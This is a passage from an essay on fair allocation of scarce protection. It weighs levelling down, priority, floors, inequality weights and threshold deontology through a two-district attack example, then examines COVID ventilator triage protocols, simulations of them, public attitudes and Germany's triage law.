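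### The levelling-down objection

Hardly anyone defends leaving the units in the warehouse. Parfit used cases like this to argue for the stronger claim that equality has no value in itself. Temkin, who defends equality, traces the name "levelling down objection" to a lecture Parfit gave in 1991, and adds that opponents of egalitarianism had long held the position.

1. If equality is valuable in itself, protecting nobody is in one respect better than protecting only North, because it leaves the districts equal.
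2. An outcome can be better in some respect only if it is better for somebody in some respect.
3. Protecting nobody is better for no one. People in North die, and people in South die either way.
4. So protecting nobody is not better in any respect, and equality is not valuable in itself.

Most egalitarians begin by replying that the first premise commits them to very little. They also value people's lives, and like Broome they can say that other things outweigh equality here. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but he would not blind anybody. Egalitarians therefore need not recommend levelling down, though this reply won't satisfy someone who thinks there is nothing good about universal blindness.

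Temkin's main reply, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, is to reject the second premise. Suppose that wicked people end up much happier than saintly ones. Many of us would think this bad in one respect, even if making the wicked less happy would do the saints no good. Or suppose that a government uses up natural resources, which also changes who meets whom and so which children are born. The people born later have poor lives, but they would not have existed under the other policy. The policy still seems worse, though it's hard to say for whom. Parfit answered that the objection doesn't need the second premise, because it is more obvious that levelling down does no good than that any such general principle is true. The remaining disagreement is over intuitions, and neither side has much further argument to offer.

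Andrew Mason instead revises the first premise to say that inequality is bad in itself only when it disadvantages someone. This seems the most useful reply for disaster planning. The planner could have protected some people in South, so the North-only plan disadvantages them and they have a complaint. If nothing could have reached South, the inequality would disadvantage nobody and there would be no reason to regret that North survived. However, this makes the badness of an inequality depend on what else the planner could have done, and some philosophers think the value of an outcome shouldn't depend on that.

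Parfit's alternative was the *priority view*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view equality has no value in itself, so levelling down is in no way good. South would get priority if people there had poorer or shorter lives. If the districts were otherwise alike, everyone would face the same death and South would get no priority.

Smilansky (2015), in *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox*, argues that our moral practice often requires making some people worse off with no gain to anyone. A possible example is punishing a murderer when the punishment will deter nobody. But he also argues that the levelling-down objection still has force against equality. If he is right, people who find levelling down absurd are not simply applying the second premise, because that premise would also commit them to condemning the punishment.

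### What protecting some people does to the rest

The third premise assumes that South is no worse off when the planner protects North. This assumption is often false, and whether it is true matters more in practice than whether equality has value in itself.

Protection can help people who don't receive it. Vaccinated people usually infect fewer others, and a hospital in North that stays open can take patients from South. Even security measures can have this effect if attackers can't see them. In 1998 the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt reported that Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets police find a stolen car, reduced car theft in general because thieves could not tell which cars had one. When protection has this effect, withholding it from North would harm both districts.

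A gas mask, by contrast, does little to protect anyone but its wearer. If protecting North has no effect on South, withholding that protection is levelling down, because people in North die and no one in South benefits.

But protecting North could also harm South. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that attackers have time to hit only one district and will choose it by tossing a coin. With no protection, 400 people die on average. If the planner protects North, the attackers hit South and 200 people die for certain. On average, the plan saves 300 people in North but leads to 100 more deaths in South. Withholding the units would not be levelling down, because it would halve the risk to people in South. People in South could also complain that the plan had exposed them to danger, which is more serious than a complaint that nobody helped them.

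In this case, protecting North still saves more people than doing nothing. But if the planner spent the 600 units on protecting South instead, the attackers would turn to North and kill 600 people, 200 more than if the planner had protected neither district. So when attackers can choose new targets, counting the people inside the protected area can give a badly misleading estimate of how many lives a plan saves.

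It is uncertain whether AI-equipped attackers behave like this. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which spend very little on security because they don't expect to be targets or are too slow to change. It predicts that AI will help attackers identify targets and that attacks will become vastly more common. Such organisations would be obvious targets if banks became too hard to break into, but that isn't evidence that attackers have switched to them. If hackers are limited by their time, as the gang that was too busy to collect a ransom during Black October seemed to be, each attack that a bank blocks may free them to go after a clinic. If AI lets them attack everyone at once, they would have attacked the clinic anyway, so protecting the bank does the clinic no further harm.

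People who have protection may also lose interest in prevention, as a company head with a bunker might. If the officials who set the security budget all live in North and North is safe, they may never pay for the extra units that South needs. Withholding protection from those officials could then save lives in South over several years.

Even when protecting some people harms others, the planner usually has better options than protecting nobody. The planner could conceal which organisations have the new defences, so that attackers can't single out those without them. The government could also protect organisations only if they help protect others, for example by requiring a hospital that gets a repair crew to share what the crew learns.

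### Equal chances and floors

Broome gives the best argument for a rule of equal chances, which is that people with equal claims should get equal treatment. Under this rule, the planner can also tell each of the 400 people who die in the example that nobody had a better chance of being saved.

The rule saves far fewer people when one group is hard to protect. If protecting each person in South takes *c* units, equal chances save 2,400/(3 + *c*) people, which is 400 when *c* is 3. When *c* is 297, equal chances are almost as bad as levelling down, because everyone has a 1% chance and only eight people survive, six in North and two in South. Protecting those two uses most of the stock, which could have saved another 594 people in North.

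A floor requires only a minimum chance of survival for each person, which limits how many lives are lost for the sake of fairness. The best argument for a floor is that losing all chance of survival is much worse than having a lower chance than someone else, because it means the planner has given up on saving you. A low floor also sacrifices few lives in the example, where each percentage point of guaranteed chance means four fewer people saved.

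A floor as low as 1% might achieve very little. It would protect two people in South, and a government could meet it mainly to say it had not abandoned the district. A floor for a whole district can also be met while some of its residents are excluded. If crews protect the 50 people in South who are easiest to reach, the district meets a 25% floor, but its bedridden residents may have no chance of protection. To prevent this, the rule has to guarantee each person a minimum chance, which may require a lottery among the residents.

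Guaranteeing everyone a minimum is harder when requests arrive over time, because a planner who is generous to the first callers may have nothing left for the last. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) studies this problem using the "fill rate", the share of each applicant's need that the planner meets. Under its proposed policy, the planner compares each new request with the demand still likely to come and gives the applicant a proportional share of what remains. The paper proves that this policy gives the best possible guarantee for the lowest fill rate. A security firm in October 2026 could have used something like it to divide its staff's hours, although a half-finished investigation may have much less than half the value of a complete one.

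Researchers who study allocation rules often measure strictness by the largest gap in chances that a rule allows, which *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (2019) calls α. When α is 0, everyone must have the same chance, and when α is 1, there is no constraint. In the two-district example, the planner can save 400 + 200α people, so allowing a gap of 50 percentage points saves 500 people, the same number as the 25% floor.

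These papers also define the price of fairness differently. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) follows Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, who introduced the term in 2011 to mean the fraction of the greatest possible benefit that is lost by choosing a fair plan. By this definition, the price of fairness for the 25% floor is 100/600, or about 17%. Percentages make it easier to compare emergencies of different sizes, but if the best plan would save six million lives, 17% is a million lives, and a government that accepted the loss as a percentage might not have accepted it if it had been stated in lives.

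### A weight on inequality

Instead of setting a minimum, the planner could treat inequality as a cost and trade it off against lives. With a floor of *f*, people in North have a chance of 1 − *f* and people in South have *f*, so the gap is 1 − 2*f*. The planner picks the floor that gives the highest score on

(600 − 400*f*) − *k*(1 − 2*f*)².

The first part is the number of people saved, and the second is a penalty for inequality. *k* is the number of lives the planner would give up to avoid the largest possible gap, in which one district is safe and the other has no chance.

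Raising *f* slightly costs lives at a rate of 400 and reduces the penalty at a rate of 4*k*(1 − 2*f*). The best floor is where the two rates are equal:

*f* = (1 − 100/*k*)/2.

This holds when *k* is at least 100. Below that, the penalty is too small to justify protecting anyone in South.

| Weight *k* | Best floor | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or less | 0% | 600 |
| 125 | 10% | 560 |
| 200 | 25% | 500 |
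| 400 | 37.5% | 450 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 420 |

A penalty that simply rose in proportion to the gap would behave very differently. The score would be

(600 − 400*f*) − *k*(1 − 2*f*) = 600 − *k* + (2*k* − 400)*f*,

which is a straight line in *f*, so the best floor is always at one end. If *k* is 199, the planner gives South nothing, and if *k* is 201, everyone gets a 50% chance. At exactly 200 every floor scores the same. Squaring the gap produces compromises because large gaps then matter more than small ones. Cutting the gap from 100 points to 90 removes 19% of the penalty, while cutting it from 10 points to zero removes only 1%, and both cost 20 lives. It seems reasonable to care most about the largest gaps, though many other curves would have the same effect and nothing in ethics singles out the square.

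The best argument for a weight is that it adjusts to circumstances. When fairness would mean giving up more lives, the planner accepts less of it. People in South may see this as the weight's worst feature, because if protecting each of them took nine units instead of three, a planner with a *k* of 200 would give them no chance.

A high weight can also bring back levelling down. If crews can't reach South, the only choice is whether to protect North. Protecting North scores 600 − *k* and protecting nobody scores zero, so with a *k* of 700 the planner would let everyone die. Egalitarians who think equality is one value among several would need to keep *k* below 600 here, or follow Mason and count only gaps that put someone at a disadvantage. The weight also has to grow with the population. If both districts and the stock were a thousand times larger, a *k* of 200 would be far too small to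 protect anyone in South.

### When lives override fairness

The weakest form applies a fairness rule only if the number of lives lost by following it stays within a limit. Beyond that limit, the planner may save as many people as possible. In the two-district example, giving the districts equal chances loses 200 lives, so the planner does so if the limit is 250 but protects only North if it is 150.

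Philosophers have mostly discussed such limits in connection with killing and torture. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes Michael Moore's version, which forbids killing or torturing an innocent person to save two or three others but may allow it when the number is large enough. This rule is attractive because it restricts what people may do in ordinary cases without requiring anyone to let a city die to obey it. Passing over South is less serious than torturing someone, so a threshold for fairness should probably be much lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a "sliding scale" on which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. On such a scale, it would take more lives to justify leaving South with no chance than to justify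 a small gap.

Oddly, a single life can change what a threshold rule requires or permits. Suppose that the planner must give equal chances unless doing so would save at least 201 fewer lives. Equal chances would save 200 fewer, so people in South have a 50% chance. If an engineer raises the estimate of the units needed to protect each person in South from 3 to 3.02, the loss passes 201 lives and South's chance falls to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more sinister example from Alexander, in which someone one life short of the threshold might endanger another person so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes permissible. An official could reach the planner's threshold without endangering anyone, perhaps just by adding a village to North on paper.

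In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis argues that thresholds have a more basic problem than a few strange cases. People who believe in thresholds seem to accept three inconsistent claims: there is a number at which a wrong act becomes right, any choice of number is arbitrary, and the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary. Some people reply that a wise person can judge where the number lies. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric" unless there is something for the judgment to be about. A more popular reply is that the boundary is vague, like the one between red and orange. But someone who puts it roughly between 50 and 60 lives still has to explain why it isn't roughly between 7 and 20.

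In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies to Alexander that the same principle applies on both sides of the threshold, namely that the most stringent obligation prevails. On this view, one more life can change which obligation prevails, just as one more gram can tip a scale. This makes the switch at the threshold less mysterious, but a planner still can't tell from it how strong South's claim to fairness is.

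Ellis's own solution suits governments rather well. Lawmakers often choose an arbitrary point within a range that is not arbitrary, because the aim of the law fixes the range. A speed limit is meant to reduce deaths and injuries without making travel too slow, which rules out 5 and 200 miles an hour, but lawmakers still have to pick a number in between. A fairness threshold could work the same way. It should be high enough that the rule sometimes protects people who are expensive to reach, since otherwise the rule would be pointless, but low enough that the extra deaths would not leave both districts without doctors, engineers and other essential workers. Governments could narrow the range by looking at what they already spend on ambulances and hospitals in remote areas, even though the same money might save more people in a city. They could then explain why the number they picked within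 that range wasn't, for example, ten times higher.

Planners could also avoid the sudden switch by capping the price of fairness. Under a cap of *N* lives, the planner would choose the highest floor that sacrifices no more than *N* lives, which in the example is *N*/400. A cap of 100 gives a floor of 25%, and a cap of 101 raises it by only a quarter of a percentage point. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) combines a switch with a cap. It puts disadvantaged patients first until this reduces the total benefit too much, then switches to maximising the total, and a single setting limits the price of fairness. For protection that a planner can divide, the simple cap seems better because it leaves less to gain from manipulating an estimate. If protecting South took nine units per person, a cap of 100 lives would still give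 people there a chance of about 6%, whereas a weight of 200 would give them none.

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, argues that a moral constraint still applies when it is permissible to act against it, which bears on how to treat people whose claims lose. She compares an entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away money she will hardly miss with a man who has to kill a bystander to stop a bomb that would kill 10,001. Each saves 10,000 lives on balance. We would be glad to see the entrepreneur take pride and pleasure in what she did, but we would worry if the man felt the same. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse", which includes guilt and anguish even though he did the right thing, and that reparations are often appropriate.

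The planner doesn't kill anyone in South, so the comparison is only partial. But it suggests that overriding fairness should leave the government with an obligation, which it could meet by compensating survivors and their families or by replacing South's old software before the next attack. Without that obligation, the government could cite the threshold every time, and South would never become cheaper to protect.

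### What a democracy could keep in place

A fairness constraint also needs lasting support from voters. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a related argument against basing policy on *longtermism*, the concern that humanity's long-term future go well. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, governments should accept enormous sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it because most citizens would withdraw their support. They also see clear moral objections to imposing it.

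Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. American agencies estimate what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and use this to calculate the value of saving one life on average. Shulman and Thornley describe a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If the measures cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. That is worth $646 billion on cautious assumptions, so the measures are justified without counting future generations.

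This calculation assumes that everyone faces the same risk. It would give the same result for a programme that protected only half the population but reduced their risk by twice as much. Shulman and Thornley don't discuss unequal protection, so what follows extends their argument. The argument initially seems to count against strict fairness. People in North are three quarters of the population, and a rule of equal chances would cut their chance of survival from 100% to 50%, so they would probably vote out any government that tried it.

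The same test gives South little protection, because a government could adopt the North-only plan and keep it for years with the support of three voters in four. A policy can be democratically acceptable and still treat a permanent minority badly. Shulman and Thornley's argument can therefore show that a fairness constraint is too demanding to last, but not that a plan without one is fair.

South could gain more from their treatment of refuges. A refuge saves few people now living, so it does badly in a standard analysis. But Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. In a precedent closer to fairness, the Justice Department once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to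 make buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that even pennies per person would justify the rule. Officials could ask people in North what they would give up to keep South from being left out. The weakness of this method is that South's protection would depend on how much people in North cared.

People might accept a stricter constraint while an attack is still unlikely. If an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the 25% floor adds only 1 in 4,000 to each North resident's risk of death, and many people run larger risks for convenience. Once the attack is certain, the same floor means that 150 people in North will die who could have lived, and the government would face enormous pressure to abandon it. A government that meant to keep the floor could store South's share of the supplies in South, and train crews there, well before anyone knew an attack was coming.

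## COVID triage rules and what they cost in lives

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in many countries feared that they would run out of ventilators, machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. Governments and medical bodies published rules for choosing who would get one. Researchers have since applied several of these rules to the records of patients who received ventilators, to estimate roughly how many lives each rule would save compared with the others. The differences are smaller than the debate about the rules would suggest, and one prominent rule may have led to more deaths.

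### How a ventilator protocol ranks patients

Most American protocols use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors score six organ systems from 0 to 4: the lungs, heart and circulation, brain, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. A higher total, out of 24, means worse organ failure. Intensive care specialists developed the score in the 1990s to describe how sick patients were, not to decide who should get treatment.

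Under New York State's 2015 guidelines, doctors first exclude patients who would almost certainly die very soon even with full treatment, then sort the rest into colour-coded tiers by score. Patients with a score of 7 or less are red and have the highest priority, those with 8 to 11 are yellow, and those with 12 or more are blue and get a ventilator only if any are left. (The published rules accidentally omit a score of exactly 7, so researchers put those patients in red.) If a tier has more patients than ventilators, a random draw decides who gets one. Doctors recalculate the score after 48 hours and again after 120, and a patient who isn't improving can drop to blue and lose the ventilator to someone else.

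Maryland's protocol gives patients one to four points for their SOFA score and adds three if another illness will probably kill them within a year. Patients with the fewest points go first. Colorado's 2020 protocol combines SOFA with an index of age and other illnesses. Both states break ties by lottery.

These details can change which of two patients gets a ventilator. Suppose one has a SOFA score of 9 and a cancer that will probably kill her within a year, while the other has a score of 13 and no other illness. New York's rules put her in the yellow category and him in the blue, so she gets the ventilator. Maryland's rules give her five points and him three, so he gets it.

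*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) found that two sets of triage rules often disagree about which patients should have the lowest priority. The study applied New York's rules and a protocol by Douglas White and Bernard Lo to 40,439 intensive care admissions from before the pandemic. New York's rules put 8.9% of admissions in the lowest tier and the White and Lo protocol put 4.3% there, but only 1.6% were in the lowest tier under both. Among patients who received a ventilator, 39% of those in New York's lowest tier survived, as did 56% of those in the other protocol's lowest tier.

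Although many low-priority patients survived, a protocol can still save lives if the patients it favours do better, and 83% of patients in New York's top tier survived. But the score is too unstable for a hard cutoff. When Wunsch and colleagues used each patient's worst readings from the first 24 hours instead of the first readings, 60% of the scores changed.

### The case for saving the most patients

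Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues gave a widely cited defence of such rules in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020). *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) summarises the four principles in that defence: get the most benefit from scarce resources, treat people equally, give priority to the worst off, and reward or promote usefulness to others. Emanuel and colleagues put the most weight on saving as many lives or years of life as possible. They would let doctors take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another with better prospects.

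The argument is that a ventilator does more good for a patient it is more likely to save. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of survival with a ventilator, another has a 20% chance, and both will die without one. Treating three patients like the second would save as many lives, on average, as treating one like the first. The second patient is therefore in much the same position as someone in South, even though each patient needs only one machine.

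Taurek's argument about the Coast Guard captain also applies to people who don't yet know how sick they will be, but it is weaker for someone with a serious heart condition, who can expect to lose out under the triage rules.

Many guidelines outside the United States also aimed to save the most people. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 guidelines, of which 13 included an express commitment to the greatest benefit for the greatest number. Fourteen appealed to equality and 12 to social justice, but the guidelines gave doctors little or no help when these aims conflicted. Aquino and colleagues also accuse the guidelines of "naïve objectivism" about medical scores, which look neutral but may not be.

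### How a survival score can carry past disadvantage

Disability-rights critics have two different complaints about survival scores. One is that a score may wrongly predict that a disabled person will die. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* (Zhu, Brenna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which SOFA uses to assess the brain. The scale is meant to measure a recent brain injury, and it rates how patients open their eyes, speak and move. Someone with cerebral palsy may have trouble speaking and moving throughout a long life. If this adds two points to a SOFA score of 6, the patient drops from red to yellow without being any more likely to die.

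Frailty scales raise a similar problem, because people who need help with washing or dressing can be scored as frail when they are in good health. Correcting these mistakes would probably increase the number of lives saved, and wouldn't reduce it, since fewer ventilators would go to people with worse prospects. Doctors could correct some of them by comparing each patient's current condition with that patient's usual condition.

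The other complaint applies even when the score is accurate. A woman who could never afford proper treatment for kidney disease may arrive at the hospital with badly damaged kidneys. Her SOFA score is higher and her chance of survival may be lower, so under the protocol her earlier lack of care becomes a reason not to treat her. Wunsch and colleagues warn that seemingly objective criteria will probably perpetuate inequities unless their designers take social factors into account. Colorado changed its SOFA score in 2021 to reduce racial bias that critics traced to creatinine, the measure of kidney function. But when a reading does predict death, ignoring it will mean fewer survivors. The same conflict arises in South, where earlier neglect may be why protecting each person takes three units.

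Zhu and colleagues want triage to draw on a richer idea of justice, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities theory. It holds that a just society secures for everyone the things a dignified life requires, such as health, play and relationships. The theory gives a good reason not to treat a disabled life as worth less. It is much less help to a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, because both patients need the ventilator to have any capabilities at all.

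Their criticism of how officials write protocols is more useful. Ontario's draft protocol of 2020 excluded people with a predicted risk of death above 80%, a group it said included people with severe cognitive impairments and people who couldn't carry out everyday tasks. The public learned of it from a news article, after it had begun to guide doctors. Zhu and colleagues note that people with disabilities have historically had no part in writing such protocols, though someone who has used a wheelchair for 30 years could have told the drafters what a frailty scale gets wrong.

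### A simulation with one ventilator for two patients

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many lives the rival protocols would save. It uses the records of 3,707 admissions of adults who went on a ventilator in a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. About 73% of these patients survived.

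Herington and colleagues then supposed there was only one ventilator for every two patients. A computer paired the patients at random and gave the ventilator to whichever of the two had priority under the protocol. Patients who got it had the same outcome as in their real records, and the researchers assumed that everyone else died. They repeated this 1,000 times for each protocol.

With a lottery, about 363 of every 1,000 patients survived. The table shows how many more survived under the other rules. "Age bands" gives priority to the patient in the younger ten-year age group, and "pure SOFA" counts every point on the scale instead of grouping scores into tiers.

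| Rule | All patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Pure SOFA | 16.7 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

*Lives saved per 1,000 patients in each group, compared with a lottery.*

The ventilator shortage causes far more deaths than any triage rule can prevent. Out of every 1,000 patients, about 363 die who would have lived if everyone had a ventilator, and age bands save only 29 of them. A doctor who could see the future would give all 500 ventilators to patients who would survive with one, saving 137 more lives than a lottery. The best rule in the simulation achieves about a fifth of that gain.

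A lottery saves 29 fewer lives per 1,000 patients than age bands do, or about 7% of those who could have survived. In the two-district example, giving everyone an equal chance saves a third fewer lives. The loss is smaller in Rochester because patients' chances of survival differed less than the cost of protecting someone differs between North and South, and because doctors could not reliably tell who would live.

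New York's rule also did little to separate patients. In Rochester, 86% of them had a SOFA score of 7 or less, which put them in the red tier. Two patients picked at random would be in the same tier about three quarters of the time, and New York's rule would then choose between them by lottery. Herington and colleagues suspect that New York and Maryland did badly because their rules had so few tiers. Pure SOFA, which has 23 levels, saved 3.6 more people per 1,000 than New York's rule, so treating patients with similar scores alike lost roughly that many lives.

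Leaving out age makes a larger difference. The best rule that ignored age saved 12 fewer people per 1,000 than age bands did. Age predicted survival well, since 93% of patients under 25 lived but only half of those over 85 did. Age bands also saved the most years of life, about 3,400 per 1,000 patients versus just over 400 under New York's or Maryland's rule, so planners didn't have to choose between saving lives and saving years. But a patient in his eighties would always have lower priority than younger patients, just as South always loses to North. Herington and colleagues add that it is uncertain whether such a rule would be legal.

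The choice of rule matters less when the shortage is mild. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved only five more people per 1,000 than a lottery and about three more than New York's rule. Herington and colleagues think the choice might then be based on simplicity, openness and public acceptance. That seems right, especially as the staff who would apply a complicated rule would also be in short supply.

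The simulation assumed that every patient denied a ventilator would die, which could distort these results. Some might have survived on oxygen from a mask, for example. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival with a ventilator and 50% without, while another has a 60% chance with one and none without. A protocol based only on survival with a ventilator would choose the first patient. Choosing the second would save more lives on average, because a ventilator raises the second patient's chance by 60 percentage points and the first's by only 40. Nobody could test this on the Rochester records, since every patient in them had a ventilator. The simulation also left out reassessment and how long each patient would need a ventilator.

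### Why the racial results were a surprise

In Rochester, 60% of Black patients and 65% of Hispanic patients got a ventilator under age bands, compared with 47% of white patients. Many critics had expected protocols like these to put Black patients at a disadvantage, and an earlier simulation with COVID patients had found that they did.

Age explains much of the difference. White patients were 64 on average, Black patients 56 and Hispanic patients 53. White patients also had slightly higher SOFA scores when they went on the ventilator. But under several protocols, White patients still did worse after Herington and colleagues adjusted for age. The area has two large hospital systems, and the researchers suspect that Black and Hispanic patients in poorer health may have gone to the other one. If so, the results reflect who goes to which hospital more than they reflect the protocols. Officials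 who want to know how a rule will affect different groups would have to test it on local records.

New York's rule came closest to giving all three groups the same benefit. Herington and colleagues say that choosing it for this reason would be a classic case of levelling down. That isn't quite right when the alternative is age bands, because New York's rule saves nine more white patients per 1,000. In a population like Rochester's 3,707 admissions, switching from age bands to New York's rule would save about 25 more white patients and about 70 fewer Black and Hispanic ones, which is a bad exchange but does benefit some people. Their description is much more accurate when the alternative is pure SOFA, because New York's rule then saves only one more white patient per 1,000, but 25 fewer Black patients and 34 fewer Hispanic patients.

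### Taking ventilators away in New York City

*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that reassessment mattered a great deal. The study covered one hospital system during the surge of spring 2020, when the city had only one known case of ventilator rationing. It simulated what would have happened if the system had added no ventilators to the 263 it had before the pandemic and had applied the state's rules once 250 were in use. The simulated crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients.

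In the simulation, 164 of the patients, nearly one in four, didn't get a ventilator or lost the one they had. About 95% of these patients lost a ventilator after a trial on it. On the worst day, doctors would have had to take 29 patients off ventilators.

Of the patients who lost out, 44.4% would have survived with a ventilator, while 34.8% of the newly arrived patients who got the reallocated machines survived. The rules would have moved about 154 ventilators from a group in which 71 patients survived to one in which 53 did, a loss of about 18 lives. The difference in survival rates just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (P = .06), so it is not certain that the transfers did harm, but there is no sign that they saved lives.

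The rules seem to have failed because they treated patients who were recovering slowly as if they had no hope of recovery. Nearly half of the patients who would have lost ventilators had been on them for a week or more and had either scores between 8 and 11 or lower scores that weren't improving. About 61% of this group actually survived. The rules put these patients in the blue tier, where a random draw decided who would lose a ventilator, so they didn't single out the sickest.

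Walsh and colleagues tried dividing the blue tier into three by SOFA score. The share of would-be survivors among those who lost out fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, which would have been a large improvement, though 24 more patients lost out overall. They tested the new tiers on the same patients in whose records they had found the problem, so the tiers might work less well in another outbreak.

They found little sign that the original rules worsened racial disparities, though the race of almost a third of the patients was unknown. Treating racial groups fairly would not have helped the patients who lost a ventilator to someone less likely to survive.

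A rule can therefore treat people unequally without saving more of them. Those who defend an unequal rule usually say that a fair one would save fewer people, and officials should ask them to prove it. If a survival score saves no more people than a lottery, even someone who cares only about the number of survivors has no reason to prefer the score. In a Rochester simulation, New York's rule saved 13 more people per 1,000 than a lottery, but the simulation left out the step that went wrong in New York City.

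### What the public thinks is fair

In August 2023, Keßler and Krumpal asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine sitting on a hospital ethics committee. Each person saw ten pairs of patients who both needed the only ventilator. The patients differed at random in eight ways, including age, chance of survival, disability and whether they had children.

Chance of survival and age had the largest effects on who got the ventilator. A patient with an 80% chance of survival was about 30 percentage points more likely to get it than one with a 20% chance, and a 75-year-old was 28 points less likely to get it than a 25-year-old. Having children added nine points and being vaccinated added eight. Disability subtracted one point, which could easily be chance. Whether a patient was already on the ventilator made no difference, though many doctors and lawyers think it matters a great deal.

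The participants also rated eight procedures from 1 ("not fair at all") to 6 ("very fair").

| Procedure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Best chance of survival first | 5.0 |
| Youngest first | 4.4 |
| Sickest first | 4.2 |
| Best quality of life after recovery first | 3.8 |
| People likely to benefit others in future first | 3.7 |
| First come, first served | 3.3 |
| People who have benefited others in the past first | 3.3 |
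| Random selection | 2.4 |

Random selection came last by a wide margin. In the last five pairs, participants could let chance decide. They did so only 20% of the time, although 62% of them did it at least once.

These answers are strong evidence that people reject a lottery that ignores everything about the patients. They are much weaker evidence about lotteries between patients with similar claims, because the experiment rarely paired such patients. Age and chance of survival each had three possible values, so only about one pair in nine matched on both. Broome wouldn't expect anyone to toss a coin between a 25-year-old with an 80% chance of survival and a 75-year-old with a 20% chance, so he could accept the results without changing his theory.

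The result on disability has a similar limit. Participants saw each patient's chance of survival separately from any disability, so the disability couldn't affect it. They seem to think disability shouldn't count in itself, which most disability advocates would welcome. The experiment doesn't show how they would handle the difficult case, in which a disability lowers someone's chance of survival.

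The participants were volunteers from an online panel, with an average age of 36 and more than 16 years of education. A sample with more people in their seventies might have been less supportive of putting the youngest first. Participants also rated "sickest first" as reasonably fair, although it often conflicts with their favourite rule, so officials should be careful about treating the ratings as instructions.

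### Germany's triage law

In 2020 German law did not say who should get intensive care in a shortage. Doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, an association for intensive care and emergency medicine, which ranked patients by their prospects of surviving treatment. Nine people complained to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, that the state had failed to protect people with disabilities, and in December 2021 the court ruled for eight of them. The court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) explains that the constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and that parliament had a duty to act because lives were at stake and the people at risk couldn't protect themselves.

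The court didn't object to ranking patients by their chance of surviving the illness they were in hospital for, since this doesn't rate the worth of anyone's life, but it objected to using long-term survival because people whose disabilities shorten their lives would regularly come last. It also worried that doctors might confuse disability with frailty or other illnesses, and found that DIVI's recommendations didn't do enough to prevent this. It left parliament to decide how to protect disabled people.

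Under a law that Germany's parliament passed in 2022, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival and had to disregard disability, age and frailty (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). Two experienced doctors normally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also banned taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

The American simulations help to show how such a law might affect the number of lives saved. In Rochester, older patients were less likely to leave hospital alive, so age and short-term survival are harder to separate than the law implies. Forbidding doctors to use age could therefore reduce the number of lives saved, even if the years patients had left were ignored. The ban on taking ventilators away might have saved lives in New York City under the rules as written, but it would probably lead to more deaths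 if doctors could better predict who would recover.

Fourteen doctors challenged the law with the support of their union, the Marburger Bund. In a decision published on 4 November 2025, the court declared it void. The law interfered with the doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, which includes choosing how to treat patients. Only a valid law can justify such interference, and the court held that the power to pass this one belonged to Germany's 16 states, not the federal parliament. The court dismissed a separate claim about freedom of conscience because the doctors hadn't described specific enough decisions. Two of the eight judges dissented.

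The court found that the wrong legislature had passed the law, so it didn't decide whether the law's content was acceptable. It did not reject the ban on taking ventilators away from patients or the rule against considering age. The duty to protect disabled people, recognized in 2021, also still stands. The result is awkward because the constitution requires protection that the federal parliament tried to provide but had no power to enact.

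In Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose treatments has a high value", 2025), Bremen's regional medical association welcomed the ruling. But the German Disability Council, an alliance of disability organisations, called it a "fatal signal" in Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025). It feared that people's protection would now depend on where they lived.

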